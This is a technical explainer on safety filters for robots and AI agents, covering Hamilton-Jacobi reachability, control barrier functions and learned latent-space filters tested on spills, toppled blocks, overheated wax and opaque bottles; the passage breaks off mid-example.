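# Extending safety filters beyond collision avoidance to semantic and non-physical harms

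## What does a safety filter need in order to work?

A safety filter is software that runs alongside a controller, checks each action the controller proposes, and replaces any action that would make a failure unavoidable. The controller, called the *base policy*, can be a hand-written program, a neural network or a person with a joystick. Control engineers developed the method for vehicles and robots, where failure usually means a crash or a fall. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brings the field's techniques under one theory, gives the examples of a four-legged robot that stays on its feet when kicked and a quadrotor that learns to hover in wind.

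The mathematics of a safety filter requires a set of situations to avoid, and it works the same way whether those situations are collisions or other harms. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) defined safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, and proposed filters for chatbots whose advice could cost a user money or lead to injury. Later work has addressed spills, toppled objects and the purchases of shopping agents. How far filters can be extended depends on whether problems involving these new harms have the elements that a collision problem has from the start.

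### States, failures and points of no return

The *state*, s, is the set of quantities that, together with the next action, determine what can happen next. For a car on a motorway, it includes the positions and speeds of the car and the vehicles around it. The *dynamics*, f, are the rule that turns the state and an action a into the next state, f(s, a). Hsu and colleagues add a third input for wind, worn motors and errors in the model, and the filter guards against the worst value of that input within a stated range.

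The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened. The *unsafe set* contains those states plus every state from which nothing anyone does can prevent failure. (Some papers use "unsafe set" for the failure set alone.) Bajcsy and Fisac illustrate the difference with a car approaching stopped traffic at high speed. Accelerating doesn't cause a collision at that moment, but it can put the car in a state where braking can no longer prevent one. A check against the failure set alone would not detect the problem until impact.

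Two functions represent these sets numerically. The *margin function*, l(s), is negative exactly in the failure set. For an obstacle, it is usually the distance to the surface, with a minus sign inside. The *safety value function*, V(s), is the lowest margin the system will reach from s onwards if it chooses every action for safety. The unsafe set consists of the states where V(s) < 0, because no choice of actions from those states can prevent failure.

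### The safety Bellman equation and the switching rule

Computing V looks as if it would require checking every possible future. The safety Bellman equation reduces the job to one step at a time:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The term f(s, a) is the state one step after action a, and V(f(s, a)) is the worst margin still to come from there. The maximum picks the action that makes this margin highest. The minimum then takes the lower of that margin and the present one, because the worst moment of the run is either now or later. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good stretch can make up for a bad one, but with a minimum, a single negative margin anywhere in the run makes V negative.

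V appears on both sides of the equation, so a program solves it by repetition. It starts with the guess V = l, applies the right-hand side to every state, and repeats until the values stop changing. This is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. On a grid, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses reinforcement learning for larger problems, but a neural network's estimate of V carries no guarantee by itself.

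Once V is available, the filter is simple. The base policy proposes an action a. If V(f(s, a)) is zero or more, the system carries out a. Otherwise, the *fallback policy* takes over and picks the action that leads to the highest V.

### A cup of water

In an example that doesn't involve distance, a tap fills a 250 ml cup at 50 ml per second. After the valve receives the command to close, the tap runs at full flow for another 0.6 seconds, adding 30 ml. Failure means more than 250 ml in the cup, and the margin is 250 ml minus the current volume. But once the volume passes 220 ml with the tap running, overflow is certain, even though the margin is still positive.

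Suppose the filter checks every 0.2 seconds, during which 10 ml flows in. The first guess, V = l, puts the threshold for a running tap at 250 ml. Three rounds of the Bellman equation lower it to 240, then 230, then 220 ml, where it stays.

| Water in the cup | Stream | l(s) | V(s) | If the base policy proposes "pour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ml | running | 50 | 20 | the filter allows it |
| 210 ml | running | 40 | 10 | the filter allows it |
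| 220 ml | running | 30 | 0 | the filter closes the valve; the cup ends at 250 ml |
| 230 ml | running | 20 | −10 | the filter closes the valve, too late |
| 230 ml | stopped | 20 | 20 | the filter keeps the valve closed |

The cups in the last two rows hold the same amount of water, but only one will overflow. The state therefore has to include the flow and the time since the valve began to close, as well as the volume. A filter that measured only the water level would have to treat both cups alike, so it would either let the unsafe cup overflow or stop anyone from continuing with the safe one.

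*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a common variant of the switching rule that tests V at the current state instead of the next one. At 215 ml with the tap running, V is 5, so the rule lets pouring continue to 225 ml, where V is −5. A filter that works in discrete steps and uses this variant needs a threshold somewhat above zero.

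### Why the guarantee covers any base policy

Hsu and colleagues prove that any such filter keeps the system out of the failure set, whatever the base policy proposes, if two conditions hold. The system must start in a state where the fallback policy works, and the filter must approve an action only if the fallback policy can keep the system safe afterwards. Safety then carries over from one step to the next because each approved action leads to a state in which at least one acceptable action remains. The filter has to keep the fallback policy available but may never have to use it.

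That is why one can put a filter around a controller nobody understands. The guarantee still depends on the model, though. A robust guarantee covers only disturbances within the stated bounds. A probabilistic guarantee allows a small probability of failure even when every assumption holds, which Hsu and colleagues find reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car.

A filter can also use simulation instead of V. It simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and approves the action only if the run ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that this tests only the fallback manoeuvre, so the filter can refuse a safe action after which the base policy might have stayed safe by itself. The share of safe actions a filter refuses is its *conservatism*, and too much of it makes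 a system useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that settled for the motorway exit because they could not find a merge to certify as safe.

### Control barrier functions

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves under a suitable controller. Everything outside the unsafe set forms the largest invariant set that avoids failure, but a smaller one will also do, and a *control barrier function* is a way of staying inside one. It is a function h of the state, and the filter keeps h from going below zero by limiting how fast it may fall. In discrete time the condition, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives it, is

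h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(s), with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

and every state with h(s) ≥ 0 must offer at least one action that meets it. With γ = 0.1, h may lose at most a tenth of its value per step. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. Instead of switching abruptly to a fallback, filters of this kind usually look for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition, a method that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out for continuous time.

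Finding a suitable h is difficult. The margin function does not always work because, as Kim and colleagues warn, a geometric constraint alone does not ensure that a safe action exists. When the cup holds 245 ml and the tap is running, the margin is still 5 ml, but no action can prevent an overflow. V does qualify in this example. Hsu and colleagues note that the safety value function, wherever it is smooth enough, is itself a valid barrier function and covers the largest possible safe set, which links barrier functions to reachability. With h = V and γ = 1, the condition reproduces the switching rule, and the cup fills to 250 ml. With γ = 0.5, the filter closes the valve at 210 ml and the cup ends at 240 ml, so the filter approaches the limit more cautiously but leaves 10 ml unfilled.

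### What collision avoidance supplies

Consider a warehouse robot that must not drive into the shelves. Sensors report its position and speed, and mechanics predicts how it will move. The failure set is the floor area under the shelves. If in doubt, the robot can brake. A designer who wants a filter against any other harm has to find replacements for the same four things:

1. Can anything measure the state?
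2. Does anyone know the dynamics, at least within bounds?
3. Can anyone write down the failure set?
4. Is there a fallback action that is itself safe?

Even in a kitchen, a safety filter can have trouble measuring what it needs to know. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a hot glass and a cold one can look almost identical to a camera. A robot can grasp either, but only the cold one is safe to hand to a person. Safety can also depend on past events. A cloth that wiped up paint is still dirty when the next task begins, even if someone has folded it so that the paint no longer shows. A filter can respond by treating every state consistent with its observations as possible, though this makes it more conservative. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the conditions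 for a filter to work at all.

Some model of the dynamics always exists, but a useful one has to rule some outcomes out. Hsu and colleagues give the extreme case, a model in which anything can happen next. It is never wrong, but it is worthless because no state is safe under it. Physics limits what a braking car can do next, but it is far less clear what limits the behaviour of a person talking to a chatbot, since the chatbot has no access to the person's beliefs or intentions. Bajcsy and Fisac would require safety under any conceivable human behaviour, though they concede that such rigid pessimism has made robots overly cautious even in routine encounters.

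Researchers long took the failure set for granted. Reachability analysis accepts a failure set of any shape in theory, but according to Nakamura and colleagues, people had in practice applied it to collision constraints that an engineer wrote by hand over a few variables. They give overflowing coffee and dishes falling from a cupboard as examples of failures that are easy to recognize in a picture but hard to write as a formula. Their latent safety filter learns the failure set from images instead.

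The fallback is the easiest of the four to overlook, because stopping seems harmless. It usually is for an empty robot arm. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, note that the robots in earlier work on emergency stops could simply brake at full force. An arm that holds an open container of liquid could spill it by braking that hard. Tsai and colleagues report a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds under a controller that ignored the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid's motion into account, the stop lasted 0.87 seconds, and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees and did not spill. The controller needed a larger state to find that stop. Hynninen and Kyrki model the liquid as a pendulum, whose angles and angular speeds take up four of the thirteen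 variables in their state.

Most guardrails for language models respond to danger by refusing to act. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusal can itself cause an accident. For example, if a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at speed and responds with an empty reply, the car will hit the obstacle.

### Semantic and non-physical harm

*Semantic harm* is harm that people recognise from what things are and mean, and that measuring distance would not reveal. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The space above the laptop is empty, so the path passes a collision check. The same path would be acceptable if the arm were carrying a dry sponge. Spills and toppled objects also count as semantic harms when the evidence for them is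 an image and no one has a formula for the safety margin.

*Non-physical harm* is damage to something other than bodies and objects, such as money, privacy or a person's beliefs. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the misuse, toxicity and privacy problems of digital AI and the physical injuries that robots can also cause.

Non-physical harms can be easier to filter than physical ones. Pandya and colleagues consider a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The bank reports the balance and each purchase subtracts a known price, so the failure set is a single inequality, about as easy to specify as a wall to avoid. Protecting a laptop on a desk from water is a physical problem, but it requires an understanding of what laptops and water are.

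Even when a chatbot's text leads to a physical failure, most of the four questions can remain open. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, the chatbot suggests taking a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. The suggestion itself is unobjectionable. The failure happens later, and the dynamics that lead to it include the child's decisions. A filter would have to predict that the child might use a metal bowl and change the suggestion to specify a microwave-safe one before the child chooses.

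## Can a robot learn to prevent spills and toppled objects?

Nakamura and colleagues designed their *latent safety filter* for failures such as sweets spilling from an open bag. To write a formula for such a spill, an engineer would have to model the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table. The filter instead learns from camera images what a failure looks like and which actions lead to one, and applies the same reachability analysis as a collision-avoidance filter.

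### Building a latent safety filter

The method starts with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a robot's observations will change after an action. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a pair of camera images, into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*. A predictor then takes z and an action a and predicts the next latent state, z′. The latent state replaces the measured state used in a collision problem, and the predictor replaces the known dynamics. The training recordings have to include bad behaviour as well as good, because the model can't predict a spill if its data contain none.

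Next, a person marks which images show a failure. From these labels, a small network called the classifier learns to give each latent state a score l(z), which serves as the margin function. Training minimises

mean over safe images of max(0, δ − l(z)) + mean over failed images of max(0, δ + l(z)),

where δ is a positive number. If δ is 0.1, a safe image adds nothing to the loss once its score reaches 0.1, and a failed image adds nothing once its score is down to −0.1. Without δ, the network could reduce the loss to zero by scoring every image 0.

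The third step is to compute the safety value function. Even the smallest latent state in these experiments has 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so reinforcement learning estimates the answer. It uses the safety Bellman equation with a discount factor γ just below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

Here E is the average over the world model's predicted next latent states. The discount ensures that the equation has a single solution but gives distant failures slightly less weight. Nakamura and colleagues keep this side effect small by setting γ to 0.9999. Suppose the margin is 1 until the failure and −1 afterwards. A failure that is certain to happen in n steps then gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ, which stays negative for n up to about 6,900, or more than seven minutes at 15 steps per second.

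All the trial and error happens inside the world model, in what researchers call its *imagination*. The training program encodes a recorded image and tries out actions on the latent states the model predicts, so the real robot spills nothing at this stage. In one experiment, each imagined run stopped after 25 steps because longer predictions become less like anything in the recordings.

At run time, the filter applies the switching rule to the latent state that the world model predicts. To allow for errors in V, Nakamura and colleagues raised the threshold from zero to a positive number ε (0.3 on the real robot). The same computation produces both V and the fallback policy, so nobody has to demonstrate how to rescue a bag that is about to spill.

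### A car, where the right answer is known

The first test used collision avoidance because nobody can calculate the true unsafe set for a bag of sweets. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 metre per second, steers left, right or straight ahead, and has to avoid a round obstacle. Its state has only three variables, so a grid computation can find the correct unsafe set. Nakamura and colleagues trained the latent filter on images from 2,000 random drives. For comparison, they trained a second filter with the same reinforcement learning but gave it the car's true state and the true margin.

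The two filters were almost equally good at telling safe states from unsafe ones. The latent filter had an F1 score of 0.984, against 0.987 for the filter with the true state (1 means no errors). Most of the latent filter's errors were false alarms, since it classed 2.1% of all states as unsafe when they were safe, and 0.3% as safe when they were unsafe.

Each fallback policy then had to steer the car from 250 starting states where a perfect controller can always avoid the obstacle. The policy given the true state succeeded from 246 of them, and the policy that worked from images succeeded from 240. Reinforcement learning therefore failed from four states even with perfect information, and using images and a learned model instead added six more failures.

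Nakamura and colleagues also trained a world model on drives with no right turns. The resulting filter classed a state as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Gaps in the data made this filter too cautious, but they can also make a filter not cautious enough.

### Blocks that may tilt but not fall

In the second simulation, a robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither falls over, so a ban on contact would rule out movements necessary for the task. The base policy was trained with a penalty for toppling, but it still knocked over a red block in 18 of 50 runs. With the latent filter, the arm knocked one over in 10 runs and lifted the green block safely in the other 40.

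| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The two middle rows show a method based on constrained Markov decision processes, a common framework in which a policy earns rewards while keeping a separate cost below a limit. The method estimates the risk that an action will later lead to a violation and blocks the action if the risk is too high. It uses the same world model and classifier as the latent filter, so the two methods differ only in what they compute from them. Halving the risk limit prevented only three more accidents in 50 runs but left 70% of the tasks unfinished. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the latent filter is less sensitive to its settings. The evidence is weak, since they report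 this test with only one threshold for the latent filter, 0.4.

One recorded sequence of 28 steps shows what the value function adds to the classifier. Halfway through, the arm hits the red blocks hard enough to knock them over. The classifier flags only the image at step 28, in which the blocks have fallen, because it learned to judge each image by itself. The value function is negative from step 14, when the blocks begin to tip. The classifier's output, l(z), is still positive then, but every action the arm could try in the world model ends with a block on the table.

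An alarm at step 14 would be too late to save the blocks, so the filter has to reject the earlier push that would topple them.

### An open bag of Skittles

For the hardware test, a Franka robot arm with two cameras had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which an operator lifted the bag safely, and 150 in which the sweets spilled. Labelling took the lead author about two and a half hours because each recording needed only one mark, at the frame where the failure began.

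To get a base policy that would reliably make mistakes, Nakamura and colleagues sealed the bag on the inside, recorded 100 demonstrations of an operator lifting it by its closed end, and trained a policy to imitate them. When given an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it (the paper gives the rates as 73.4% and 26.4%). In three of the four filtered spills, only one Skittle fell out. In the worst filtered run, 24% of the Skittles fell out, while the unfiltered policy often lost about 85%.

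The same filter hardly affected a second policy that had learned from careful demonstrations. That policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one without it. The filter also let a person steering the arm by remote control lift the bag freely by its open end. It took over when the person pulled up sharply on the closed end, and slowed them down when they moved the bag from side to side.

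To test how far the filter transfers, Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement known to cause a spill, using bags and backgrounds missing from the training data. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red bag on a black cloth. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and whose contents have a different weight. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder, which comes from a large pre-trained vision model, represents all these bags in a similar way, while the transition model has only learned how a Skittles bag moves, so this time the gap in the data made the filter too permissive.

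The proof from classical safety filters doesn't carry over to this system. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong and nobody has worked out how their errors combine. Even if the Bellman equation were solved perfectly, any assurance would be relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. A new constraint also requires a new value function. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, sorts safety claims by whether they rest on formal guarantees, statistical support or empirical results. Under this classification, the evidence for the Skittles filter is empirical, from 15 runs per condition.

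### Small corrections instead of a switch

The Skittles filter either leaves the base policy alone or overrides it completely, so a robot can avoid a spill and still never get the bag off the table. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the switch with a control barrier function. In latent space, its condition on the action becomes

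Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (V(z) − ε), with 0 ≤ α < 1.

Q(z, a) is the safety value of taking action a and then acting as safely as possible. On the robot, α was 0.85 or 0.925, so the value's margin above ε could shrink by at most 15% or 7.5% per step.

The earlier filter's value function, V, is a poor fit for this condition. In an idealised case, the classifier scores every safe image 1 and every failed image −1. Ignoring the discount, V is then 1 wherever failure is still avoidable and −1 everywhere else. Any action that keeps failure avoidable passes the test with the same value, even if it brings the robot close to the point where failure becomes unavoidable. To correct the robot early and gently, the filter needs a V that decreases gradually as the robot approaches that point.

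A person who labels images can say whether sweets have spilled but would struggle to say how close they are to spilling. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore obtain the slope from the same yes-or-no labels. They add a penalty to the classifier's training,

mean of (‖∇l(z)‖ − β)²,

which they compute at points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. ‖∇l(z)‖ is the steepness of the score, and the penalty pulls it towards a chosen value β. In a simulation with a car, this reduced the largest jump in the score within a run by 86%, from 1.2 to 0.17, without making the classifier less accurate.

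They also prove a bound on how steep V can be:

L_V ≤ L_l · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ L_f) }, provided that γ L_f < 1.

L_V and L_l are the maximum steepness of V and of the margin, and L_f is the largest factor by which one step can drive neighbouring states apart. Under the stated condition, if the margin changes gradually, so does V. The result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove the paper's further claim that a smooth V requires a smooth margin. The condition is also demanding, because with the γ of 0.9999 from the earlier experiments, L_f must stay below about 1.0001. A block at its tipping point violates this, since a tiny difference in angle decides which way it falls.

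The second obstacle is the training data for Q. In the earlier method, the fallback policy chooses the actions during training, and it may never grasp the bag. The estimates of Q are then least reliable for the actions a working robot proposes. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues instead drew half of the training runs from a task policy. Without this mixture, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials in one hardware test.

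In the car simulation, the base policy avoided the obstacles in 41% of 100 runs, and both the switching filter and the barrier filter raised this to 100%. When both filters used the smoothed margin, the barrier filter's corrections were 45% smaller on average than the switching filter's. However, smoothing the margin had made the switching filter's corrections larger. Compared with the switching filter using the original margin, the reduction is about 27%.

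The test with a bag of Skittles gave a clearer result. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions: one from which the base policy always spilled, one from which it never did, and one from which it sometimes did. A trial counts as a stall if nothing spills but the robot never lifts the bag.

| Filter | Success from "always spills" | Success from "never spills" | Success from "mixed" | Spills overall | Stalls overall | Success overall |
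|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 10% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, original margin | 0% | 100% | 15% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smoothed margin | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but with two of them the arm stalled in the trials that would otherwise have ended in spills. Only the barrier filter with the smoothed margin guided the arm to a successful grasp. Even with this filter, the arm stalled in 60% of the trials from the mixed position, partly because the filter's corrections sometimes led the arm into situations that the base policy had not been trained on.

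The search for the closest acceptable action is fast enough for a real robot. Because Q rates an action directly, the filter can compare 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. Running the world model on each candidate instead took 115 milliseconds for 30 candidates and ran out of graphics card memory at 50. Like the first latent filter, this one has no formal guarantee because it relies on learned components.

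### Eggs, wineglasses and liquids

The M&M's failure suggested that a latent filter is vulnerable to changes in dynamics that the camera can't show. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, tested this with a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg must not fall on the table or land upside down, and the outcome depends on how slippery the spatula is. They varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. (Similarly, a camera can't see whether an opaque bottle contains rice, a case that *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) examines.)

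The filter assumes the worst of the world model's plausible predictions rather than averaging over them, much as a classical filter guards against the worst wind within stated bounds. Held-out recordings determine how large the set of plausible predictions is. The filter misses real dangers if the set is too small and treats almost every action as dangerous if it is too large.

In a simulation in which a robot tilts one block to slide another off it, Seo and Bajcsy randomised the sliding block's mass, friction and bounce. One base policy failed in 54% of runs, both without a filter and with an ordinary latent filter, but in only 19% with the robust version. With the physics held fixed, the ordinary filter lowered failures from 56% to 39%, and the robust one lowered them to 18%. On the real robot, with a world model trained on 900 recordings, the robust filter lowered the failure rate from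 44% to 13%, while the ordinary filter prevented failures on only some of the spatula surfaces.

When a robot hand turns an object between its fingers, a drop is easy to define but much harder to predict. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) counts the object as dropped if it is more than 30 centimetres from the hand. Predicting a drop is hard because the hand has 16 joints and the fingers constantly make and break contact. The paper's safety filter is a network that adds a correction to every action of the base policy. In training, it receives a reward for each step without a drop, and larger corrections reduce that reward by an adjustable amount.

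Chuang and colleagues tested the hand on 4,800 target positions with a lightbulb and plastic versions of a knife, a wineglass and a rubber duck. When a motion-capture system tracked the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts, but the share of targets the hand reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46. The wineglass accounted for 40 of the remaining 46. The camera-based estimates of its position were occasionally far off, which may explain why the filter helped so little with the wineglass.

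In simulation with the rubber duck, small corrections again did better than switching. The hand dropped the duck in 9.1% of attempts without a filter, 8.2% with a switching filter based on reachability, and 4.5% with the learned corrections. It reached 92.1% of targets without a filter, 79.3% with the switching filter, and 91.3% with the corrections. However, the learned approach loses some of a classical filter's independence from the base policy. Chuang and colleagues train their filter on top of one base policy, and the latent barrier filter also uses data from a task policy.

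A robot carrying liquid in an open container can also rely on an explicit model. *Integrated planning and control for obstacle-aware spill-free liquid transport* (2026) describes a robot that plans its path so that the liquid should not slosh, and reports successful transport around obstacles in simulation and on hardware with different containers and liquids. The approach needs no images of spills, but an engineer has to supply an approximate condition for slosh-free motion. It also prevents spills through the robot's own plan, whereas a filter has to handle whatever another controller proposes.

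### Measuring damage

A count of spills or drops misses other harm that a robot does on the way to its goal. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, added a damage measure to two existing robot simulators and built 32 household tasks around it. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses points through excessive force, extreme temperatures or contact with liquid. Each kind of damage follows the same pattern:

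damage per step = Λ · max(0, exposure − threshold)

For liquid, the exposure is the number of simulated droplets that touch the object. A laptop has a low threshold and a high Λ, the rate at which damage builds up, while a waterproof object has a high threshold or a Λ near zero.

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a robot control model from the chip maker NVIDIA, without training it further for these tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts, but safely in only 8%. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which scores 24 robot policies on harms such as damaged furniture, disturbed objects and spills, also finds that the policies with the highest success rates are not necessarily the safest. In a small trial on a real robot arm, some attempts also completed the task unsafely.

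Health could serve as a margin function for a safety filter. If failure means any object's health drops below 95, the lowest health minus 95 is negative exactly in the failure set. This margin also falls gradually as damage accumulates, whereas a spill classifier learns only from yes-or-no labels. Balaji and colleagues used health for training instead. They removed damaging episodes from the demonstrations for two tasks, placing a cereal box on a shelf of fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop, and then ran the resulting policies on a real robot. The policies behaved unsafely in 15% of 20 trials, compared with 75% for a policy trained on demonstrations from operators who had no damage display. Safe completions rose from 5% to 65%.

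The measure exists only in simulation, so people had to judge the real trials by eye. Its formulas simplify the physics of breaking, burning and soaking, and someone has to set each object's thresholds by hand. For real images, Nakamura and colleagues suggested that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, could label failures instead. *SafeCasa* (2026), a benchmark that classifies both successes and failures as safe or unsafe, trained such models to recognise physical safety in household tasks and found that they still could not do so reliably.

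## What does a filter miss when it relies on a learned representation?

A latent safety filter works from a compressed version of what its sensors record. If the sensors or the compression leave out a fact that matters for safety, the filter cannot recover it. In classical control, a designer lists the state variables, so a filter can allow for a range of values when one is hard to measure. A learned latent state contains only what training put there, so the filter cannot account for uncertainty about a quantity that the state omits.

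*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* distinguishes two forms of the problem. In an *estimation gap*, the observations don't reveal whether a failure is already happening. In a *prediction gap*, they reveal a failure once it happens but don't contain enough information to predict it.

### Overheated wax

In an experiment designed to create an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. Failure meant the wax exceeding 72°C. The base policy left the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it in time. One filter received only colour images, and another also received infrared images, which show temperature. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

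The camera-only filter intervened, on average, before the wax reached 72°C, but its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. The world model seems to be the cause. When predicting 16 steps ahead, the camera-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one recording, it predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm was lifting the pan, an error that gives a fallback policy trained inside the model little incentive to lift.

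In a simulated version of the test, a car starts in a hot zone and has to leave before it overheats, but the camera shows the damage only after the car has left. The filter with infrared drove the car out of the zone. The camera-only filter stopped the car inside the zone, where it overheated but no image showed a failure.

The researchers also looked for a way to detect an estimation gap before anyone deploys the filter. They used mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

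I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I by H(Y) gives a score between 0 (the observation reveals nothing about the label) and 1 (it determines the label). For the wax, the score was 0.221 with the colour camera and 0.801 with infrared. The camera looked much better when measured by accuracy, with 87% against 97% for infrared, because a classifier can be right most of the time by usually answering "safe" if most images are safe.

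The score is a lower bound, estimated with a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output. A better classifier might find more information in the same images.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the experiment on the prediction gap, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. More than five visible grains outside the bottle counted as a spill. One world model used only a camera, while another also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. The base policy proposed actions in *chunks* of 16 steps, and each world model predicted the probability that a chunk would cause a spill.

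In 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake only once.

The mutual-information score doesn't detect this problem. It was 0.962 for the camera, since spilled rice is easy to see. The paper therefore adds a second test, in which each model receives three frames from a new recording and predicts whether the next 16 steps will be safe. The overall scores were still almost identical (F1 of 0.988 for the camera and 0.991 with touch), but when the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right 75% of the time.

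### Two remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to put the missing sensor on the robot, but in the wax experiment the sensor also helped when it was available only during training. A third wax model received colour images but was trained to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. With its filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

This didn't add any information to the camera image, and the mutual-information score stayed low, at 0.15. The model became better at predicting the effect of lifting the pan, but it still could not infer how hot the wax was. Its filter intervened at about 67°C on average, compared with about 71°C for the filter that had infrared at run time, and its timing varied much more from trial to trial. The robot therefore often lifted the pan earlier than necessary.

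For the rice, the researchers changed the filter's threshold, ε, rather than the model. The filter rejects a chunk if its predicted spill probability is at least ε. They used *conformal calibration* to choose ε from recorded failures. They collected 50 runs that ended in a spill and noted the probability the model had predicted for the chunk that caused each spill. They aimed to accept at most 12% of spill-causing chunks, so they set ε to the sixth lowest of the 50 probabilities.

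If a new spill comes from the same source as the 50 recorded ones, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the chunk only if that probability is among the lowest six, so the chance of accepting it is 6/51, or 11.8%.

The calibrated threshold was 0.24 with touch and 0.02 with the camera alone, so the camera-only filter had to refuse any chunk with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more. Each filter let the robot spill in 14% of 50 runs with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of runs and the camera-only filter in 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter as safe as the other one, but it also made it refuse many more harmless pours.

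### When two states share one latent state

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show why some of this conservatism is unavoidable. Let Φ(s) be the latent state that the sensors and the encoder produce from the true state s. The *fibre* of a latent state z is the set of all true states that lead to it:

fibre(z) = { s : Φ(s) = z }

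A latent filter sees only z and the proposed action a, so it must make the same decision about a for every state that the encoder maps to z. Suppose a is safe in one of these states but a *hazard* in another, meaning that the fallback policy could no longer prevent a failure afterwards. Whether the filter allows or blocks a, its decision is wrong for one of the two states. This applies to every classifier, value function or barrier function that takes z as its input, however well it is trained.

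If two states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same representation. A better encoder can keep information that another discards, but it can't recover information the observation never contained, such as the temperature of wax or a listener's beliefs.

Fibres are hard to count in practice because a neural network gives almost every image a slightly different latent state. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into *cells*. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If cell j contains n_j safe actions and h_j hazards, then

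overlap = (sum of n_j over cells with h_j ≥ 1) / (sum of n_j over all cells).

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe actions in those cells. The overlap, which is the share of safe actions in those cells, is therefore the smallest share that such a filter can refuse. The filter reaches this minimum by refusing only those cells.

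As an example, take 200 recorded tilts of the opaque bottle, 160 of them safe:

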